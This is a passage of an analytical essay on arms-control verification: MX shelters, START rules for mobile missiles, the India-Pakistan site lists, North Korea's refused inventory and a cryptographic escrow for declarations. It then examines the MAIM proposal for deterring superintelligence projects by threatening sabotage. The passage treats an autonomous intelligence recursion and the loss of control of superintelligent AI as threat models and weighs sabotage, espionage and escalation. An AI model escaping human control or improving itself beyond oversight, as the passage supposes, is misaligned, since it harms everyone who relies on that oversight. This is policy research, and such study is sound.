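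The dummies made the check harder to design because a satellite looking through the port had to be able to tell a dummy from a missile, while the two had to look identical to every sensor outside the shelter. It is unclear how the Air Force meant to meet both requirements. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), a public summary, left out the verification details because they were classified.

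GAO doubted the ports were needed, since the controlled assembly and delivery should have been enough to prevent undetected missiles. The Air Force estimated that the ports, barriers and other additions would cost about $1 billion.

Soviet negotiators objected for a different reason. SALT II banned new fixed launchers, and they regarded every shelter as one. The Americans replied that a shelter couldn't launch anything without the equipment that arrived with the missile. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of OTA's 1981 study, describes this dispute and a more serious problem that would arise if the Soviet Union built a similar system. With roads, trained crews and thousands of empty shelters already in place, it could take missiles out of storage and quickly exceed a treaty limit. It might also add missiles secretly. An accurate count would therefore have given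 little assurance that the Soviet Union would still be within the limit a year later.

The number of shelters needed depended on the size of the Soviet arsenal, so the hidden force also relied on what the Soviets disclosed. Soule and Davison estimated that a system built to preserve 1,000 American warheads would cost $27 billion if a future treaty limited the Soviet force of multiple-warhead missiles to about 3,900 warheads, and $63 billion if that force grew to 23,000. Protecting the system against 4,500 warheads on stored missiles that American intelligence had missed could take 5,500 more shelters, at up to $14 billion. A state that hides its weapons among shelters therefore has a strong interest in making its rival's arsenal countable.

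President Reagan canceled the shelters in October 1981, before construction began. His administration argued that the Soviet Union could add warheads as fast as the United States could add shelters. GAO reported that the Air Force expected building the system and running it until 2000 to cost about $34 billion in 1978 dollars, or about $70 billion with inflation. OTA had warned that construction might bring as many as 250,000 people to thinly populated parts of Nevada and Utah and turn thousands of square miles of rangeland into desert. According to EBSCO's history, local politicians first welcomed the jobs, but opposition grew, and in May 1981 the Mormon Church came out against the plan. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, attributed the plan's failure to its expense, the ecological damage it would cause, and Utah residents' reluctance to become the main Soviet target.

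None of these reasons concerned the counting method, which nobody ever tried. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos in Wyoming, whose locations the Soviet Union had known for years.

### Declared bases for missiles on trucks

The Soviet Union deployed its own mobile missiles in the 1980s. The SS-25 traveled by truck and carried one warhead, and the SS-24 traveled by train and carried ten. American officials, worried about uncounted missiles, proposed banning mobile ICBMs in 1985 but dropped the demand in 1989. START I, signed in July 1991 and in force from December 1994 to December 2009, allowed mobile missiles under detailed rules. Each side could have up to 6,000 warheads on up to 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*, with no more than 1,100 of those warheads on mobile ICBMs.

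The rules for road-mobile missiles gave the other side a lot of information, but very little about where a launcher would be in a war.

| Rule | What the other side learned | What it did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted areas | The location of each garrison, which could cover at most 5 square kilometers and hold at most ten launchers | Which launchers were at home on a given night |
| Deployment areas | The region around each base, at most 125,000 square kilometers, where launchers normally moved | Their routes and hiding places |
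| Dispersal notices | Which bases had sent out their launchers, and when | Where the launchers went |
| Displays for satellites | How many launchers were at the chosen garrisons for a few hours | Where they went next |
| Inspections | Whether the launchers and missiles at a base matched the declaration | The positions of launchers in the field |

The two sides had to keep this information current. Under the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, a notice of changed data had to include the coordinates of any affected silo, base or deployment area. For a mobile missile, it also had to include a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The two governments did not have to publish the serial numbers or their requests for displays.

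A declared garrison was a good target as long as the launchers stayed in it. One half-megaton warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a restricted area, since it could destroy launchers of this kind within about 7 kilometers, an area of about 154 square kilometers. By the area-attack calculation used earlier for China's launchers, an attacker would need at least 812 warheads to cover a deployment area of the maximum size, 125,000 square kilometers. Six such areas would take 4,872 warheads, almost all of the 4,900 that START allowed on an attacker's ballistic missiles. The attacker would need fewer if the deployment areas were smaller or the launchers had to stay on a few roads.

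A 1988 estimate shows how much the survival of mobile missiles depended on warning. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988) quotes an analysis by Representative Les Aspin and his staff of a planned American force of 500 small missiles on armored trucks. The Soviet Union would have needed 112 of its largest missiles to destroy 90% of the force if the trucks were spread over 4,000 square miles, as was likely in peacetime. If a warning allowed the trucks to spread over 28,000 square miles, it would have needed 787 of those missiles, but it had 308. The article was written in support of buying mobile missiles, but the difference follows from geometry, because covering seven times the area takes seven times as many missiles.

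The garrisons were therefore exposed mainly to a surprise attack in peacetime, and the declaration made such an attack only slightly easier. The SS-25 stood in rows of garages with sliding roofs, which American satellites had been photographing since the missile entered service. The same declaration would have added more to the exposure of a state whose garrisons looked like ordinary warehouses.

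The treaty also let a state hide its launchers in a crisis. In peacetime, launchers could leave their restricted areas for training and maintenance, but could leave the deployment area only to move to another base. In a crisis, the state could order an *operational dispersal*, sending launchers away from their bases to protect them, and they could then leave the deployment area as well. The state did not have to report the dispersal until after it had begun, and could suspend inspections and displays until it ended.

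A state could therefore cheat by bringing out undeclared launchers while nobody was allowed to count. START partly addressed this by letting inspectors visit a base after a dispersal exercise. They counted the launchers that had returned, added those the owner said were still away, and checked that the total did not exceed the declared number.

In ordinary times, each side could check the other's road-mobile launchers by requesting a display up to seven times a year. Each request could name one or more restricted areas at a single base, containing no more than a tenth of the other side's launchers. Within 12 hours, crews had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them, then leave them there until 18 hours after the request so that satellites could count them. Seven requests could cover up to 70% of the force in a year, but the owner never had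 to put more than a tenth of it in the open at once. An attacker who used a request to hold launchers in place would still have had to find the other nine-tenths.

The United States also counted missiles at the factory. American inspectors lived near the plant at Votkinsk, where Soviet and later Russian workers assembled the SS-25, and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Votkinsk served as the kind of choke point that the Air Force had planned for MX. A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists this monitoring alongside the data exchanges and short-notice inspections. The factory checks let Washington monitor production without learning where a finished missile would be deployed. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* also limits, for each deployment area, the special vehicles that load missiles onto launchers. Without these vehicles,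 a crew would have found it hard to reload a launcher with a missile from storage.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, dropped the separate ceiling on mobile missiles, the limits on the size of deployment areas and the permanent inspectors at Votkinsk. Each side still had to declare its bases, exchange data twice a year, report movements of missiles by serial number and accept up to 18 inspections a year.

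Most of New START's verification had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and both Russia and the United States later stopped sharing the treaty data. The treaty's expiry on February 5, 2026, ended the last legal limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, along with their treaty duties to declare bases, admit inspectors and leave the other side's satellites free to observe. Each country still knew where the other's silos and old garrisons were, but it could no longer get a reliable count from the other side of the launchers and missiles added since the last data exchange.

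### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

Under START, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their fixed silos without promising not to attack them. India and Pakistan also exchange the coordinates of fixed nuclear sites, but each promises not to attack the other's.

Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 made Pakistan fear a similar Indian raid on its enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, agreed informally that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites. Their governments signed an agreement on December 31, 1988, and it entered into force in January 1991. It forbids each country from taking any action to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, or helping anyone else do so. The agreement covers reactors; plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or separate plutonium;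 and stores with significant amounts of radioactive material.

Every January 1, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. Neither publishes its list. The agreement provides no inspectors and no procedure for challenging an omission, and it does not require either government to disclose what a plant produces, how much material it holds or how it is laid out. The exchange does not cover the number or location of either country's warheads, missiles or mobile launchers.

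The lists may be incomplete. In the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly left out one enrichment plant. This would fit the governments' incentives. Listing a large power reactor reveals almost nothing, because anyone can find it on a map, and the owner gains a promise that the enemy will not bomb it. Listing a secret plant gains the same promise but gives up the secrecy that already protects it, so a government that doubts the promise will leave the plant off. The risk is that an enemy could then bomb the unlisted plant and say it did not know what the building was.

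Military warhead storage sites are the hardest case. They contain nuclear material, so the definition may cover them, but outside analysts generally assume that neither country lists them. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Rumors spread that India had struck the Kirana Hills, near the Pakistani city of Sargodha. Many analysts think Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons in tunnels there. An Indian air marshal denied the strike, and the IAEA reported that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation.

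Neither country is known to have attacked a listed installation during the fighting, although India hit several major Pakistani air bases. The agreement may have helped by identifying which places were off limits. But both governments also had reason to fear nuclear retaliation and fallout near their own borders, so the agreement's own effect cannot be measured. On January 1, 2026, less than eight months after the ceasefire, they exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year.

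An exchange like this can survive a war because neither side has to believe that the other's list is complete, and neither loses much by handing over its own. The same low demands would make it of little use for disarmament, where the unlisted plants matter most.

### North Korea and the target list

At the Singapore summit in June 2018, Kim Jong Un promised to work toward the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean Peninsula but did not specify the order of steps. American officials wanted an early and complete inventory of North Korea's weapons, nuclear material and sites. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter in Pyongyang that October, and Kim reportedly refused. According to the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, Kim argued that because the two countries did not trust each other, Washington would not believe the list and would ask for another. Other reports attributed the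 refusal to fear of giving the United States a list of targets.

The inventory would have been useful to an attacker. Outside estimates of North Korea's arsenal at the time ranged from about 20 warheads to 60, so American planners could have learned a lot from a reliable total alone about how much they were missing. In November 2018 researchers at CSIS reported that they had identified 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases. If each base held the same number of missiles and an attacker could destroy 95% of those at any base it knew, it would destroy about 62% of the missiles by knowing 13 bases and 95% by knowing all 20. American intelligence may already have known about the other seven, in which case the inventory would have added much less, but North Korea could not tell whether it did.

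Two earlier declarations had also gone badly for Pyongyang. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more, and the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 it declared about 38 kilograms of plutonium, and the talks collapsed in a dispute over how to check the figure. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant that the declaration had not covered.

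By 2018 American officials suspected that North Korea had another enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang. Kim could avoid two risks by not submitting an inventory. If he left Kangson out, Washington could accuse him of lying, and if he included everything, he would expose sites that the United States might not have found.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory who had visited North Korea's main nuclear center several times, thought it was a mistake to insist on a full declaration at the start because Kim would regard it as surrender. A harsher reading is that Kim never intended to disarm and used the target list as an excuse. His refusal fits both explanations, since meeting the American demand would have been dangerous even for an honest government.

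### Committing to a list before revealing it

Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten, then at Princeton University, tried to remove that difficulty in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), using North Korea as their example. In their scheme, a state completes its whole declaration at the start but reveals the entries gradually, as negotiations advance and inspectors check each site.

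The method relies on a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing one digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unknown text from its fingerprint or find two texts with the same fingerprint.

The state would proceed as follows:

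1. It writes one entry for each site, giving the location and what is there.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and computes the fingerprint of the two together.
3. It gives the fingerprints to the other side and keeps the entries and random numbers secret.
4. When the negotiations call for it, the state opens one entry by handing over the text and its random number.
5. The other side computes the fingerprint for itself. If it matches the one received at the start, the state has not changed the entry, and inspectors can visit the site to see whether it is true.

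The random number prevents a rival from guessing the coordinates. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometers, or 1.2 billion squares measuring 10 meters on a side. If an entry contained only coordinates, a rival could use an ordinary graphics chip to compute the fingerprint of every square and check for a match in seconds. With a random number of 256 binary digits, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each square.

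Suppose a state has five sites and hands over five fingerprints in January. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Secret text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old reactor at A, no warheads | 7c1e |
| 2 | Enrichment plant at B, no warheads | b930 |
| 3 | Missile base at C, 6 launchers | 05af |
| 4 | Tunnel at D, 12 warheads | 42d7 |
| 5 | Tunnel at E, 8 warheads | e61b |

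In March the state opens entry 1. The other side confirms that the text produces the fingerprint 7c1e, and inspectors visit the reactor. The other side still knows nothing about C, D or E, except that the list has four more entries. The state could hide the number of entries too, by adding blank ones or combining all the fingerprints into one.

In June the state decides to keep three warheads and rewrites entry 4 to say that the tunnel holds nine. The new text produces a different fingerprint from 42d7, so the change is obvious when the state opens the entry. The state also can't drop or add an entry unnoticed, because it has already handed over five fingerprints. Nobody else has the random number needed to open entry 4, so the state can refuse to open it, but the refusal is itself a warning sign.

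The fingerprints can't reveal a site that the state left off the list. Suppose the state has a sixth tunnel, at F, with ten more warheads. All five entries open correctly, and inspectors find exactly the 20 warheads declared, but the state still has ten undeclared ones. To catch this, the other side needs its own evidence that F exists. It can then ask the state to open the entry for F, which the state can't do because it never made one.

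The early commitment makes this kind of lie riskier. If the state revealed its sites in ordinary installments, it could wait until someone asked about F and then include F in the next one. With the escrow, it has to choose its omissions before learning what the other side knows. If the other side has secretly found two of the six sites and the state omits one at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the other side knows about it. If the state omits two, the chance that at least one is known rises to 60%. A careful state would omit its best-hidden sites, so the real chances would probably be lower. The other side may also hesitate to name a site if that would expose a spy.

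An entry also describes a site only as it was on the day the state wrote it. If trucks move the 12 warheads out of tunnel D in February, inspectors relying on an entry that was accurate when written could find an empty tunnel. The state would have to commit to a new entry whenever something moved, and inspectors would need a way to check the movements. For missiles, START handled this with serial numbers and notices.

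Philippe and his colleagues' scheme delays exposure, and how much danger that avoids depends on the order in which the state opens the entries. If the state opened the entries for the tunnels first and the talks failed in June, its rival would have a confirmed list of warhead stores. If it began with the old reactor and dismantled the weapons at each remaining site soon after opening that site's entry, its rival would never have confirmed coordinates for more than one armed site at a time. The state can also move mobile launchers out of a site before opening its entry, but it can't move an enrichment plant or a data center.

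The scheme adds a new danger, because someone has to compile the full list and keep it, along with the random numbers, perhaps for years. A spy who stole both could compute the fingerprints and compare them with those the state had handed over. A match would confirm that this was the same list the state had given its negotiating partner, so the spy would not have to wonder, as with an ordinary stolen document, whether it was incomplete or a plant.

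## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

The cryptographic escrow would let a state declare its weapons sites but reveal their locations to a rival only later. In March 2025 three Americans proposed nearly the opposite for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They argued that the great powers should keep their most ambitious AI projects visible to each other and open to attack, so that neither could race for dominance without the other stopping it. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

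### The danger it answers

*Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that a state with sole control of it could develop weapons its rivals could not counter, and they compared such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would have reason to disable the project first, whatever the rival promised.

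An *intelligence recursion* could turn a small lead into a large one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines the term as fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to AI assisting human researchers. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a country that started six months before its rival would have done five years' worth of research by the time the rival started.

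Some scholars doubt that even such a lead would let one state dominate the others. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker could not test its plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command computers from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a state that trails in AI but hides its missiles well can tolerate a rival's lead and has less reason to attack data centers. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could be enough to start an attack.

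Mueller's RAND colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no moment when one country pulls decisively ahead. Even a brilliant scientific discovery would need testing, and a new weapon would have to be manufactured. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no government can stake its security on the companies being wrong. Their argument gives governments good reason to watch closely, but it is weaker evidence that governments would risk a war.

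The proposal combines a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects anyway with a recommendation that they make this threat orderly, because slow progress under mutual threat is safer than a race. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney put rough probabilities on the forecast, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thought China had a 60% chance of delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and the United States then had a 60% chance of backing down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a forecast can be unlikely even if each of its steps is more likely than not.

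### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues ranked the possible attacks by severity, as Cold War strategists had done with the steps toward nuclear war. A state begins by spying on its rival's projects. If it finds a threatening one, its hackers or agents can quietly spoil the training, so the model turns out worse than expected and the owner may not know why. Open cyberattacks come next, for example on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Physical strikes on data centers follow, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought would probably be unnecessary. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI, or to widen the conflict.

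According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down after each one and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. The paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), a report by the American consulting firm Gladstone AI, concluded that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centers for months. Recovery could take that long because some of the equipment is hard to replace, and much of it comes from China. The report also warned that a hostile supplier could build means of spying or sabotage into the equipment before delivery, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Gladstone removed sensitive details from the public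 version, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also covers the cost of disabling only one data center, while stopping a country's AI development could mean disabling dozens and keeping them disabled.

### What states would have to leave exposed

The threat works only if each government can recognize a rival's dangerous project in time and damage it badly enough to matter. The project's owner must also know this in advance and believe that the other government would act. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended several measures to maintain these conditions.

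"Superintelligence Strategy" advises states to build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and create less pressure for revenge. But this would also make an attack easier to order, because a president who would never bomb a data center in a suburb might consider bombing one in a desert.

They also wanted rivals to be able to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. A data center used to answer consumers' questions may look the same from above as one used to train a superintelligence, and a frightened government might attack the wrong one. Inspections could reduce this risk. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could also verify the location of chips and use AI to help inspect data centers.

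Governments would also have to discuss which activities they found intolerable and what they would do at each step. Otherwise a state might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

A government could try to escape the threat by putting its data centers underground. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this would take several times as long as ordinary construction and leave less money for chips. The government would also have to remove an enormous amount of heat. A rival could still use hackers and insiders or attack the site during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

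Delaney says supporters of MAIM could also stop short of the highest grade of cybersecurity. Rivals could then watch a project and disrupt it by hacking, and would be less tempted to use missiles. But an intruder who can watch a project can probably also copy the model. In a comment on an essay criticizing MAIM, a defender of the proposal counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The company that paid to train the model would object, and criminals or terrorists could also exploit the weaker security.

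### Hidden weapons and exposed projects

Nuclear deterrence also depends on each side leaving its cities open to attack while hiding or protecting its retaliatory weapons well enough to survive a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, preserved this arrangement by limiting the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. MAIM would leave AI projects exposed as well.

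| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a rival finishes its project |
| What should be safe | The weapons that would retaliate | The means of sabotage |
| What should stay exposed | Cities and industry | The largest AI projects |
| Effect of hiding or burying it | Hidden weapons make a first strike less attractive | Hidden projects make sabotage harder and rivals more suspicious |

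If a state thinks of its data centers as a strategic force, like missiles, burying or concealing them looks prudent and even stabilizing, because a rival that cannot destroy them gains little by attacking. But MAIM depends on rivals being able to sabotage AI projects. Concealment weakens that threat and is evidence that the state may be preparing a bid for dominance that nobody will be able to stop.

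Mazarr objects that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this description. They call MAIM a form of preemption, compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say they used the nuclear analogy mainly to explain the idea. An attack on an AI project succeeds by stopping the project, so MAIM does not need a secure second strike and can work even if the victim never learns who attacked.

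The comparison with Iran fits preemption better than it fits deterrence between equals. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was struck in June 2025, whereas China and the United States both have them. The strikes also left inspectors unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was. If an attack on an AI project had a similar effect, the attacker would damage that project but no longer know where to find the next one.

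Disclosure can change a rival's wish to attack as well as its ability. Suppose a state hides its AI project, and a worried rival has a 20% chance of attacking it and a 50% chance of succeeding if it attacks, so the overall chance of losing the project is 10%. If inspections show that the project is harmless, the chance of an attack might fall to 5% even as its chance of success rises to 90%, which reduces the overall risk to 4.5%. If the inspections instead confirm the rival's fears, and the chance of an attack doubles to 40% with the same 90% chance of success, the risk rises to 36%. MAIM's supporters can therefore regard transparency as protection for a state that is not racing, but a state that is racing would avoid it.

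### Seeing the danger in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks governments would often misread what they saw. He notes that MAIM relies heavily on signs that are easy to count, namely compute, chips and data centers, but better algorithms can produce a large advance without much change in any of them. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models.

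American analysts could also mistake a harmless project for a threat. If they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, they might conclude that it was racing ahead in AI, sabotage the project and provoke retaliation.

A government that feared a missed warning much more than a false alarm would accept many false alarms. Suppose its leaders think domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as a successful preventive attack and its consequences. If they simply compared expected harm, they would attack as soon as they saw more than a 10% chance that the project would lead to domination. At that threshold, about nine in ten attacks would hit projects that posed no such threat. A rival that understood this might attack first to protect its own projects, and Arnold describes how such fears could reinforce each other.

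Secrecy makes the problem worse because a state that wants to avoid sabotage has good reason to understate its progress. Arnold expects states to spread false information to do this. Spying can also cause disputes, because an agent placed in a laboratory to check for danger can steal the research.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would have the same effect without MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects in any case, and that transparency measures would give them better information. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it does not show that two governments could remove enough of it to act safely. MAIM also makes each error more serious, because governments that follow it act on what they see.

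MIRI argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations unless it can detect them, and it may need the inspections to do so. It could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI. MIRI thinks this would look like blackmail, and that states would have good reason to resist it.

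The problem is less circular if espionage already gives a partial view. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a state could use what its spies report to press for more information. Leading states may tighten security at their laboratories once they take the threat seriously. How well outsiders can find the largest data centers is a separate question, because a building is easier to observe than the research inside it.

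### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is easy to define, but AI research advances by many small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should prompt China to act if the United States slowly approaches superintelligence. Each step may look too small to justify an attack, and a determined state could keep every step small on purpose.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help, would be a clear enough threshold, and they think a rival would be justified in disrupting it. They also argue that a threshold can deter without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American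 power grid. The vague threat may have deterred such an attack, but hostile governments may simply have had no reason to try one so far.

MIRI worries mainly that this threshold comes too late. AI systems take over research gradually, and the same model that writes ordinary software can help design its successor. By the time research was unmistakably autonomous, a rival might have very little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They add that if this proves wrong, states can use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

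MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But an earlier limit would also stop a good deal of harmless AI development, and it would make the size and location of data centers the main facts states had to disclose. MIRI does not object to enforcement by force. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban.

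### How much time sabotage buys

An attack on a data center may only delay the owner. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild its data centers, train the model elsewhere, or spread the training over several sites. The algorithms and any copies of the model survive.

The delay depends on how fast the country is adding chips. Suppose its compute doubles every year because it installs as many new chips in the next year as it has now, twice as many the year after, and so on. If an attack destroys 90% of its compute but leaves the chip supply intact, the country regains its old level in about 11 months. In the table, its compute before the attack is 1.

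| Time since the attack | Compute without the attack | Compute after the attack | Delay behind the original schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 2 months |

The calculation favors the defender because it assumes that buildings and electricity for the new chips are ready on time and that investors keep paying for them. The government could also restore its most important project to full strength by giving it the compute that survived. If the project had been using 20% of the country's compute and the attack destroyed 80%, the remaining 20% would be enough.

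Attacking the chip supply would cause a longer delay. Most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But an attack on Taiwan's factories would affect the world economy and could start the war that MAIM's graduated steps are supposed to avoid. It would also do little about chips the rival had already installed, so it would be most effective early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

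Cyber sabotage also has limits. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so MIRI expects them to notice many kinds of interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. The chips in a country's data centers differ in type and belong to several companies, and an operator who notices an attack on one site can warn the others or switch off the power. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen by April 2025, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides' AI progress but didn't stop it. These were exercises with a few players, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do.

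Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM is useful if it slows the race, makes the most dangerous methods riskier and forces a rival to spend money on protection instead of research. They do not claim that sabotage can stop a determined state forever. They hope to prevent a destabilizing bid for some years, until states can agree on a system with better verification. A delay of months could matter a great deal during a recursion, but it would be worth much less if the victim used the time to move its project underground and became more determined to finish it.

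### Burying a project, or spreading it out

The threat of sabotage encourages owners to protect their projects, but protection takes time. A rival that sees workers digging a huge underground data center knows the site will be harder to destroy in three years than it is today. If the rival thinks it may eventually need to attack, it has a reason to do so during construction. Dispersal can create the same pressure, because a rival may want to act before a project spreads to more sites than it can find or damage.

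Hendrycks and Khoja see this pressure as part of the deterrent. A state that insisted on hardening its project and refused inspections would confirm its hostile intentions, and its rival could respond accordingly. But a government might bury its data centers because it feared terrorists or expected a war unrelated to AI. Under MAIM, rivals would treat this defensive measure as a sign of aggression, and the government could hardly prove otherwise without opening the site to inspectors.

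A country that discovers a rival's site during construction does not always attack it early. The United States knew about Iran's Fordow plant before it was finished but did not bomb it until 2025. It had bombs that could reach the plant and had years to try negotiating first. A rival without such bombs, or one that expected AI to start recursively improving itself within months, might feel it had less time.

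Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, keep rivals unsure of its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed thresholds. It resembles the way states protect nuclear forces, and it would leave the United States free to race for a decisive lead. The defender of MAIM who commented on their essay called such a threat of retaliation "effective hardening", because it can protect a data center that has no physical defenses.

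RAND researchers have developed a less aggressive version. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering and hide, disperse and harden important parts of their AI systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also model their strategy on the stabilizing developments of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would accomplish less, and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They don't present this as a way to win or slow the race.

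These proposals reduce the incentive to attack. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the danger, adopting the proposals also means giving up the main way to stop a reckless rival. A promise not to interfere is reassuring only if each government can accept what the other may build. The choice between MAIM and the RAND proposals depends heavily on whether superintelligence would arrive as a sudden, decisive advantage or as a series of smaller ones.

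### The risk of war

A government that attacks a data center in a nuclear-armed country cannot be sure how the victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the possibility of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore the threat of sabotage.

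In 2025 Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Mueller and Iskander Rehman, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If most of the compute for advanced training is at a few very large sites, attacking only those would be more practical than attacking hundreds of targets, at least until the owner moved the work.

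Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would begin with milder measures. Delaney adds that escalating gradually can show the rival where the limits are and that the state is serious. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that sabotage would be the aggressive act. They regard it as self-defense against the aggression of pursuing total dominance. Few governments saw it that way in 2025, when training an AI model was an ordinary business activity and a missile strike on a data center would have been shocking. Opinion may change, as it did about nuclear deterrence. Attackers have since struck data centers in wars with other causes.

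Even with these steps, the attacks least likely to start a war are also the least likely to stop a project. MIRI explains this with the distinction between *denial*, which makes an action likely to fail, and *punishment*, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. Sabotaging a project is denial, which strategists usually consider steadier. But if sabotage causes only a short delay, a determined state seeking world dominance will accept it. The rival then has to threaten something the state values more, such as its economy or armed forces, and MAIM becomes a threat of punishment with the usual dangers of escalation.

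### Unequal rivals

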